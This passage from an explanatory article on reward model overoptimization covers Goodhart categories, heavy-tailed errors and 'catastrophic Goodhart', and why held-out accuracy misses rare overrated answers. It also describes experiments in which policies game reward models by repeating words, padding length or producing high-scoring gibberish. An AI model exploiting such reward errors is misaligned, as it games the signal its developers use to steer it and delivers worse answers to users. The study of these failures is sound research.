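The two errors differ much as interpolation differs from extrapolation. A proxy's noise can be estimated from data in the ordinary range, so the first error can be corrected without data from outside it. In the first example, halving every value would remove the disappointment, though it wouldn't change which answer ranks first. Correcting the straight line in the second example requires knowing how the goal behaves when x is above 1.

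Manheim and Garrabrant call the missing term a case of model insufficiency. Here, very precise data between 0 and 1 could in principle reveal the curve. They also describe a change in regime, in which the relation itself changes past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. The earlier example, in which people like more detail up to 300 tokens and then find it tedious, is a change in regime.

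### How Gao and colleagues divided their curves

Gao and colleagues proved that if the gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward must keep rising with the proxy. The same holds approximately for noise confined to a small range. Since the gold reward in their experiments eventually fell, they concluded that the noise had some other distribution or that another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

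They then matched the categories to the coefficients of their fitted curves. The proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, with a slope greater than the coefficient a. They interpret this difference in slope as regressional Goodhart and attribute the coefficient b, which makes the gold reward eventually fall, mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, the fall in b as reward models grow means that larger models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers. Their formula also implies that retraining on fresh comparisons reduces the loss associated with b but not the loss from regressional Goodhart.

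This division is plausible, but Gao and colleagues did not test it by checking which answers lay outside the training data. "Noise" here means the part of the proxy's error that looks random across the policy's answers, although the proxy would make the same error every time it scored the same answer. It does not come from random mistakes in the gold model's labels, which contained none.

Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of both extremal and causal Goodhart. The failure is extremal if longer answers stop being better outside the training data, and causal if the policy adds words without the information that made long answers good. A policy that pads its answers to 2,000 tokens could show both failures. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their curves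 may not hold for models that can.

### Why heavy tails defeat a KL penalty

Whether noise alone can ruin optimisation depends on how often it takes extreme values. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. In symbols,

e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every s > 0.

Normal distributions have light tails, and financial returns are a standard example of heavy ones.

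*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL limit does not cap the average score when the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail. For any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy stays within the budget and exceeds the target on average.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t, and scale down the rest. A fraction c/t of the answers now contributes at least t points each, so the average score rises by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

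(c/t) · log [(c/t) / P(X > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero as the threshold rises. The table gives the cost of raising the average score by at least 10 points (c = 10) for three tails.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL cost, power-law tail (t^−3) | KL cost, exponential tail (e^−t) | KL cost, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
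| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats | 5 million nats |

In the last row, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy 99.999% of the time. Kwa and colleagues also proved that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't rise much when the KL divergence is small. If the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the goal stays about where it started. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result applies to language models because a policy can give every complete text whatever probability the construction requires.

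The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues treated a reward model's score as the true goal and created a proxy reward by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a small Pythia model on the proxy reward, adjusting the penalty to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. The policy ended up writing "the" over and over, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this.

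A different penalty can also help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the average proxy reward finite for a broad class of tails, including some heavy ones, though a finite proxy reward can still be wrong.

### Why light, independent errors are safer

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error and the goal are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty raises the average goal without limit, provided the goal itself has no upper limit. The intuition comes from the tilted policy, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), where V is the goal and X is the error. Because X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of the goal and cancels out. The goal therefore shifts upwards exactly as it would with a perfect reward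 model at the same β, although the error still accounts for some of the KL divergence. This argument requires the average of e^(X/β) to be finite, which is true for normal errors and never true for heavy-tailed ones.

They obtained similar results for a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If a heavy-tailed error produced the extreme score, the selected answer meets the goal about as well as a random one. If each further unit of error is increasingly unlikely, an answer with a very high score most likely also meets the goal well.

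Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with a standard deviation of 2 for the goal and 1 for most of the errors, so the proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.89. With normal errors, the goal kept improving up to n = 65,536. In five of six combinations with heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student-t), the goal peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined.

With errors between these extremes, selection can stop helping without doing harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that with exponential errors and a goal confined to a fixed range, the goal's expected value levels off. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, as opposed to a strong one, where it does harm. Power-law errors produced the strong kind, with the goal's expected value rising and then falling back to that of a random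 choice.

They suggest that with heavy-tailed errors, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, that threshold would be about the top half of candidates, and at 0.99 the top 14%. But heavy-tailed errors do little harm if the goal has an even heavier tail, because an extreme proxy value then usually comes from an extreme goal value.

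### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked close to normal. Starling's were ambiguous. They included one outlier and more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, but a standard estimate of the tail was consistent with a light one. The researchers then had a Llama chat model generate 16,000 shorter sequences, and Starling's scores for these were close to normal. They also ran a targeted search and found no scores high enough to make the low-KL construction work.

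These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for these two models, but they don't rule out rare, badly overrated answers. If the reference policy writes such an answer once in a million tries, 16,000 samples have a 98% chance of missing it. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, the best policy wrote one such answer 55% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for best-of-n. Errors confined to a small enough fraction of top scores have almost no effect at small n, so a test at one n cannot guarantee safety at a much larger n.

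The measurements also cover only scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, but it doesn't show whether the error is independent of the goal. Gao and colleagues' reward models led to overoptimization, which light-tailed, independent errors would not have produced. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on the goal.

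### When worse answers have larger errors

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every goal value and is never heavy-tailed. Goal values are normally distributed with a variance of 1. Mediocre answers, with goal values between −1 and 1, have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error. More than 99% of the answers with a proxy value above 4 are then mediocre, because errors large enough to lift a mediocre answer above 4 are much more common than goal values above 4. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected goal value approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, the top of the mediocre range, because the best mediocre answers need slightly less error to pass.

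The result is worse if the poorest answers have the largest errors. A normally distributed error with standard deviation σ reaches a high value s with probability roughly e^(−s²/(2σ²)). When s is large enough, a group of answers with a larger σ gets nearly all the top scores, even if its average score is lower. Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n then converges on the quality level with the most variable errors. In their simulations with n up to 512, the goal began to fall in four of the six cases where errors were largest for poor answers, and in the worst of these it ended below random choice. In all six cases where errors were largest for good answers, the goal was highest at n = 512.

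Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derived a rough formula for when the decline sets in. Suppose correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at around

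n = exp [(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong answers and have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 270,000 samples if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 7 if it is 1.5. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether a developer ever encounters the problem.

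Dependence between the error and the goal can also be far more damaging. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the expected goal falls to minus infinity, even though the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. Worse answers have heavier-tailed errors in this case, so the answers with extreme proxy values get worse as those values rise.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reached a more reassuring result for one kind of dependence. They let the goal and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is about

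m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the goal varies more than the error (a > b), this fraction is always positive, so more selection still raises the goal. The fraction can be negative only if the error varies more. For example, it is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. But then the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among ordinary answers too, so the proxy was a poor guide to the goal from the start. Covariance alone can't make the goal rise and then fall, because jointly normal variables have the same straight-line relation everywhere. In the examples that do produce a fall, the spread or the tail of the error changes with quality.

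Majka and El-Mhamdi also studied a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. In this case, selection drives the goal to its minimum and, surprisingly, does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

Real reward models sometimes fail in this way after very little selection. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of them, all on the same code-writing task, the four top-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With InternLM2-7B, selection lowered correctness from the start, and by n = 32 it had fallen 17.1 points. The answers were ordinary outputs of unmodified language models, so these failures did not require bizarre text, although the code may have been unlike the reward models'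 training data.

The shape of the score distribution predicted these failures poorly. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a cap on n would help, the spread of the top scores did no better than chance, while a measure that also used the correctness of the top-scoring answers did very well. However, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the estimated tail of the scores to decide how cautiously to select answers for each prompt, and reports better results than fixed rules.

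### Which errors each category explains

Regressional Goodhart explains why selected answers are usually worse than their scores suggest. For example, the highest-scoring of 16 equally good answers was overrated by 1.77 points. The effect occurs both inside and outside the training distribution. In its simple form, with light-tailed noise independent of quality, it doesn't explain why answers get worse.

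Extremal Goodhart fits errors in which a reward model extends a learned trend too far, for example by adding points for length well beyond its training data. The term refers to the proxy's failure on the new answers, and covariate shift is the change in the answers that exposes this failure. If the policy also pads its text to gain those points, part of the failure is causal Goodhart.

Neither category quite covers the scores that comparisons leave undetermined. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relation between proxy and goal. In the example with four answers, the scores of the repetitive texts relative to the sensible ones were arbitrary from the beginning, so they had no relation to the goal that could collapse.

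Across many such groups of unfamiliar texts, however, arbitrary scores behave like noise with a large spread. Most texts that no sensible writer would produce are also poor answers. If reward models' errors vary most on such texts, the worst answers have the most variable errors. Under these conditions, even normally distributed noise can make best-of-n do worse than choosing an answer at random. Errors on texts unlike the training data may therefore look extremal when one follows a single feature beyond the data, and like quality-dependent noise when one considers all possible answers together.

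## Why can accuracy on held-out pairs not reveal these errors?

Developers mostly choose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs. These pairs come from the same pool as the training pairs, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that a model correctly scores answers unlikely to enter that pool.

### Equal accuracy, different winners

Held-out accuracy depends only on the scores of the answers in the test pairs. Suppose two reward models give identical scores to every answer that the data distribution can produce, and different scores to all other answers. They will order the same pairs correctly on any test set from that distribution, however large. Their held-out loss and calibration will also be identical, because both depend on the same score differences between paired answers.

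In the earlier example with four answers, a reward model that scores D at −2 and one that scores it at 3 both give the higher score to the majority's choice in each of the two compared pairs. The majorities are 75% and 60%, so if the two pairs are equally common, both models have an expected accuracy of 67.5%, the highest possible on these pairs. But best-of-n returns a sensible explanation with one model and repetitive text with the other. A reward model can therefore rank first on a benchmark and still give high scores to gibberish, as at least one leading model has done.

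### An answer too rare to turn up

Few answers have zero probability under the training distribution. A test set could include some of the answers that are merely rare, but it would have to be very large.

Suppose one type of answer makes up 1 in 100,000 of the answers in the data. A test set of 10,000 pairs holds 20,000 answers, so it contains 0.2 answers of this type on average and has an 82% chance of containing none. If one does appear and the model misorders its pair, that error is one of about 2,500 that a model with 75% accuracy makes on the test. The type can change the model's true accuracy by at most 0.002 percentage points, while the sampling error in a test of this size is about 0.43 points.

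Now suppose that all answers deserve the same score, but the reward model scores this type 10 points too high and everything else correctly. If the reference policy writes the type with probability p and its excess score is s, the tilting formula gives its probability under the best policy as

p·e^(s/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(s/β)).

With p at 1 in 100,000 and s at 10, the best policy writes this type of answer 18% of the time at β = 1 and over 99.9% of the time at β = 0.5. The plain Bradley–Terry model that Afsharrad and colleagues tested made errors this large, putting some benchmark pairs in the wrong order by as much as 20 points.

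The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to the ideal end point, and real training may stop long before. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that errors on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect training of a fixed length. Their theorem compares a policy trained on the true reward with one trained on a reward that is wrong only for a certain set of answers. The probabilities that the two policies give to any event differ by at most ε up to time T if the set's initial probability is below

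2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error and B the length of the longest feature vector describing an answer.

The exponential in this formula makes the guarantee fragile. With Δ and B both equal to 1 and ε at 1%, the mis-scored answers must have a total probability below about 1 in 1.1 million at T = 1, and below 1 in 24 billion at T = 2. The theorem covers a simplified policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. It also requires every mis-scored answer to be improbable, which would not be true of many errors. For example, a reward model whose score keeps rising with length probably mis-scores ordinary answers somewhat too, and a policy can lengthen its answers step by step.

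### Order without size

Accuracy counts a pair that the model misorders by 0.1 points the same as one that it misorders by 10, but the size of the error matters in reinforcement learning. At β = 1, overscoring an answer by 0.1 points multiplies its relative probability by 1.1, and overscoring it by 10 points multiplies that probability by about 22,000.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, construct a reward model that multiplies every true score by a constant c. The order stays the same, so the pairwise error, the share of pairs that the model misorders, is zero. But the average squared error is (c − 1)² times the average squared true score, which grows without limit as c rises. If the true scores are 1, 2 and 3 and c is 100, the model has perfect accuracy and an average squared error of about 45,700. Rescaling does no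 harm in best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning this one is equivalent to dividing β by 100.

Accuracy can also make a good model look bad. In a second construction from Sriraman and Block, most answers have nearly equal true scores, and the model's score for each answer is off by a small amount ε, up or down at random. The average squared error is ε², which can be arbitrarily small. If 90% of the answers have true scores within ε/2 of one another, the model still misorders at least 20% of all pairs. These mistakes do almost no harm, because the answers it confuses are almost equally good.

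### Twenty-five reward models that agreed on the test set

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) came close to running the thought experiment with two reward models that differ only outside the data. In *Helping or Herding?*, they pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

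The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on conversations with an assistant, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Some of these disagreements were probably between answers of similar quality. However, the answers a model chose also got significantly lower scores from models with different pretraining than from models that shared its pretraining. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

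The models had all learned from the same comparisons with the same loss, so their disagreements came from the random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore tried combining five reward models into an ensemble, hoping that the others would give ordinary scores to an answer that one model overrated. But the lowest or median of the five scores is meaningless if each model has its own free constant c(x) for each prompt, so the researchers added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

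Ensembles of reward models improved best-of-n results on Reddit summaries. A single reward model of the largest size produced a win rate of 85.3% against the original policy, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 90% for five from separate pretraining runs. The judge for these figures was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they used a different judge that had not seen those comparisons. Evidently, a judge trained on the same pairs can share the errors it is supposed to detect.

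The members of an ensemble can share errors as well. About 8% of the assistant's answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against three of the five members, or against the whole ensemble, the share rose to roughly 50%. Training against an ensemble also doubled the length of the Reddit summaries. On a third task, which rewarded summaries for factual consistency with their source, training against any of the members led to short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the data, in which case their agreement is not evidence that a score is right.

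### When the test pairs come from another dataset

A simple way to test a reward model on less familiar answers is to use preference data that someone else collected. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, while studying weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. In the experiment below, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and tested it on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs and on two other datasets about helpfulness.

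| Training method | HelpSteer3 (held out) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Weak model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Weak labels, with a bonus for confident predictions | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Weak labels, chosen with the strong model's reasoning | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Weak labels, with a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

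The model trained on plain weak labels was 21 percentage points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3, and did only slightly better than guessing. The weak labels were not the main cause, since the model trained on the original labels lost 18 points. Held-out accuracy was also a poor guide to which method would transfer best, since the method with by far the lowest accuracy on HelpSteer3 had the highest on Anthropic Helpful.

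The correct labels may have changed along with the answers, so this is not pure covariate shift. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, but the two datasets also had different annotators with different instructions, and GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback. Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what makes an answer helpful. This pair of datasets is also unusually hard. Across all the combinations that Le and colleagues tested, a model trained on the original labels of another dataset scored on average 5.2 points lower than one trained on the target dataset.

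### Does higher accuracy give a better policy?

Developers care about accuracy because they expect it to predict how good the policy will be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models built from the same Llama model. They flipped a different share of the training labels for each one to vary their quality. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench. They also divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

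Accuracy predicted the share of the gain, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n with 1,280 answers and 0.61 for reinforcement learning (1 would mean identical rankings). But proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different gains.

If a proxy's errors were normal noise, independent of the gold reward, accuracy would be all one needed to know. Wen and colleagues derive an integral for this case, which simplifies to

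share of the proxy gain that is real = cos²(π(1 − accuracy)).

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain would be real, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% of it would be. Their best-of-n results sometimes departed clearly from this curve. With one model as the gold reward, the gold score hardly fell as n grew. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Accuracy on held-out pairs presumably doesn't capture where the errors lie or how they depend on quality.

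Later experiments with more varied reward models found weaker correlations. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of benchmark scores. The rank correlation between accuracy and the rise in gold reward stayed below 0.4 for every language model and was negative in some settings. The earlier result may differ because Wen and colleagues made their models by flipping labels, which produces large differences in quality of a single kind. When they varied the amount of training data, the correlation for best-of-n was much lower than when they varied model size. Accuracy may be useful for identifying poor reward models but much less useful for ranking decent ones.

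Two other reports fit this reading. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report on training reasoning models, found that RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but that a higher score did not necessarily produce a better policy. Answers grew longer and longer in training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model, while their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out a judgement instead of computing a Bradley–Terry score. The two had comparable accuracy on standard benchmarks. When the researchers trained a policy against each, the reward rose steadily in both cases, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

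### Accurate but slow, wrong but harmless

Not every gap between accuracy and outcome comes from errors outside the data. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow. Such a model puts all answers in the right order but gives almost the same score to every answer that the policy is likely to write. The policy then has little reason to prefer one to another. The theorem states that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

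(variance of the scores across the policy's answers)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. A far less accurate model can be quicker if it scores one good answer much higher.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy against several reward models, all rescaled to the same range. One was the gold reward with the differences between its scores shrunk, which kept its accuracy at 100%. The gold reward rose significantly more slowly when the policy trained against this model than against less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had one of −0.28. The exact figures mean little because there were so few reward models, one of them built to make the point. Accuracy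 mattered more in longer training, where the gold reward eventually levelled off with the less accurate models and in some cases fell.

Some mistakes that lower accuracy do no damage, and a few even help. An answer that scores below the policy's current average usually becomes less likely during reinforcement learning, so it rarely matters if the reward model ranks two such answers in the wrong order. Shang and colleagues describe a policy that can write an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8, and many bad ones worth −1. If the mediocre answer is much more common than the excellent one at the start, training on the true rewards makes the policy favor the mediocre answer, and it can stay stuck there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly to the excellent one. When Shang and colleagues stopped counting mistakes about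 low-scoring answers, accuracy usually became a better predictor, though still a weak one.

### Better test pairs

The choice of test pairs affects how well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimizing against a reward model. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by their gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the chosen answers came from near the top and the rejected ones from the middle. Such pairs are harder to rank than a good answer and a terrible one, and they resemble the choices that matter once a policy has improved. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for reinforcement learning from 0.64 to about 0.67. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models follow individual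 users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with the results of both best-of-n and reinforcement learning than other benchmarks' scores do.

Evidence on testing with the policy's own answers is mixed. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's answers ordered 76.2% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. A model trained on the policy's answers got 63.0% and 66.0% respectively. The first model looks much better on UltraFeedback pairs, but models like it trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing with the policy's own answers, which raised the correlation for reinforcement learning from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64.

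In both experiments, the policy wrote its test answers before any optimisation. Those answers are closer than another system's to what the reward model will have to score, but they don't include whatever the policy learns to write later. Keeping the policy near its starting point should therefore make accuracy more informative, and it did in further runs by Wen and colleagues. Raising the KL penalty from 0 to 0.05 increased the correlation from 0.48 to 0.67. At a penalty of 0.1 the correlation fell to 0.63, a drop they attribute to the penalty starting to dominate the reward.

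### A guarantee for best-of-n

With best-of-n, accuracy has a firmer theoretical basis. If a reward model orders every possible pair correctly, the answer it selects is always the best of the n. Sriraman and Block extended this to imperfect models. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the reference policy. Compared with any other policy, best-of-n loses at most about

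n · e · log(1/e) + (a term for good answers that n samples may miss),

where e is the pairwise error on the reference policy's answers. They also proved that, in the worst case, no other method of sampling and scoring can do much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

The guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. If the model misorders 1% of pairs, the first term of the bound reaches 1 at n = 22, ignoring a constant factor. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing from that point on. If the model misorders 10% of pairs, the bound guarantees nothing from n = 5. Actual results may be much better than this worst case.

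The guarantee also depends on using win rate as the measure. An answer slightly worse than its rival and a disastrous one each count as one loss, so the size of an error has no effect on the win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error gives no comparable guarantee about the average true reward.

### What a larger test set changes

Larger test sets are more likely to include rare types of answer. For a 95% chance of including at least one example of a type, a test set needs about 1.5/p pairs, where p is the type's share of the answers. For each test set size, the table shows the rarest type the set would probably include and how much the reward model would have to overrate that type for the best policy to write it half the time. That amount is about β · log(1/p). The table's values are for β = 0.1 and equal scores for all other answers.

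| Test pairs | Rarest type likely to appear | Excess score that makes it half of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1.11 |
| 1 million | 1 in 670,000 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 670 million | 2.03 |

Each tenfold increase in the test set raises the excess score by only 0.23 points. With a billion pairs, an error of about 2 points on a slightly rarer type of answer could still make that type half of the policy's output without one example appearing in the test. If one did appear, somebody would still have to notice it among all the ordinary mistakes. A larger test set makes no difference for answers that the data distribution never produces. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the correlation between accuracy and outcome also levelled off as the test set grew.

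Fresh pairs from the trained policy are far more efficient. If a policy has come to write the overrated type 18% of the time, 100 pairs of its answers contain about 36 examples. But once the policy writes that type more than 99.9% of the time, as in the example with β = 0.5, only about 1 pair in 2,400 contains both an overrated answer and an ordinary one. In nearly all the others, both answers are of the overrated type, and the reward model could rank every such pair correctly while scoring both answers 10 points too high. Comparing the trained policy's answers with the reference policy's would expose the error.

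## What do searches for high-scoring nonsense find?

Researchers can search for overrated answers instead of waiting for one to turn up in a test set. They run an optimiser that looks for text with the highest possible score, then read what it produces. If the text is plainly bad and the score is high, they have found an error in the reward model. Several teams have done this, mostly with reward models that do well on benchmarks.

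### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for errors in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to get high scores from it. Before scoring, a fixed substitution replaced each token the language model wrote with an unrelated one, so the reward model received meaningless text. In one setting the substitution shuffled the vocabulary, and in the other it used a different model's vocabulary. For comparison, they also scored strings of random tokens and answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 to the same 100 prompts. They repeated the experiment on a sister model based on Qwen3-8B.

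| Text | Llama model, average score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen model, average score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, other model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.6 on the Llama model. A text that repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages, scored 43.8.

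The shuffled gibberish outscores GPT-5's answers by 26 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means people would choose GPT-5's answer about 4 times in a trillion. On the Qwen model the gap is only 7 to 9 points, but the formula still gives a probability above 99.8% that people would prefer the gibberish.

### Most strange text scores low

Despite these results, reward models don't overrate everything unfamiliar. None of the 800 random strings that Zhang and colleagues scored on the Llama model beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The strings' scores also varied little, and the best of eight averaged −2.3, only about a point above the overall average. If the scores for a prompt were normally distributed with that spread, GPT-5's average would be some 27 standard deviations away, and random sampling would never reach it. Yet the search found gibberish that scored far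 above GPT-5's average, so the measured tail of a score distribution is a poor guide to the highest score a search can reach.

Before any training, the shuffled gibberish also scored badly. It averaged −18.2 on the Llama model, well below random tokens, and only about 1% of it outscored GPT-5. The reward model gave three kinds of worthless text average scores of −18, −3 and 44 on the same prompts. If all nonsense deserves the same score, at least one of these averages is off by about 31 points or more. So errors on unfamiliar text go in both directions, and optimisation selects the ones that raise the score.

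Reward models also make errors in both directions on readable text, scoring some good answers low and some bad answers high. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) found both kinds of error by using a reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards such answers. Simpler methods that didn't use the reward model, such as random edits, found overrated bad answers about as well but mostly failed to find underrated good ones.

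A search of much shorter texts found different kinds of high-scoring answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the top answers were sensible words like "love" and "wonder". They then searched for longer answers that scored high or low on that model. The highest-scoring ones were ungrammatical but on topic, including a garbled tribute to authentic love that scored 9.7. Meaningless fragments of computer code scored lowest, at about −17.

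In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, text full of code fragments scored highest. This may not conflict with the results of Christian and colleagues, because the two teams used different reward models. Length could also matter, because Christian and colleagues searched only texts a line or two long, and short pieces of the gibberish also scored badly.

Christian and colleagues also found that more common tokens tended to score higher, in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever and in seven when it asked for the worst. After they controlled for how positive each word was, the tendency remained in two models for "best" and eight for "worst". How common a word is should have no bearing on whether it answers the question, so they suspect that the effect comes from the underlying language model's pretraining.

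### A jump in the last 256 tokens

Zhang and colleagues cut the gibberish from the setting with another model's vocabulary to various lengths and scored the pieces with the Llama model. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens but above 30 at the full 2,048.

That is a rise of more than 23 points over 256 tokens, or about 9 points per 100 tokens, compared with 0.4 in the earlier worked example, where the score rose linearly with length. A line or smooth curve fitted to the first 1,792 tokens would not have predicted this. A reward model's scores can evidently change abruptly on answers unlike its training data, even if they follow gentle trends on ordinary answers.

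It is less clear that length itself caused the jump. Cutting a text short also removes its ending, and reward models usually compute the score from the hidden state at the last token. The final 256 tokens may therefore matter because of their content rather than the length they add. Removing tokens from the beginning instead would help separate the two explanations. The search also rewarded only complete texts, so it had no incentive to raise the scores of shorter pieces.

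### Readable answers that are still poor

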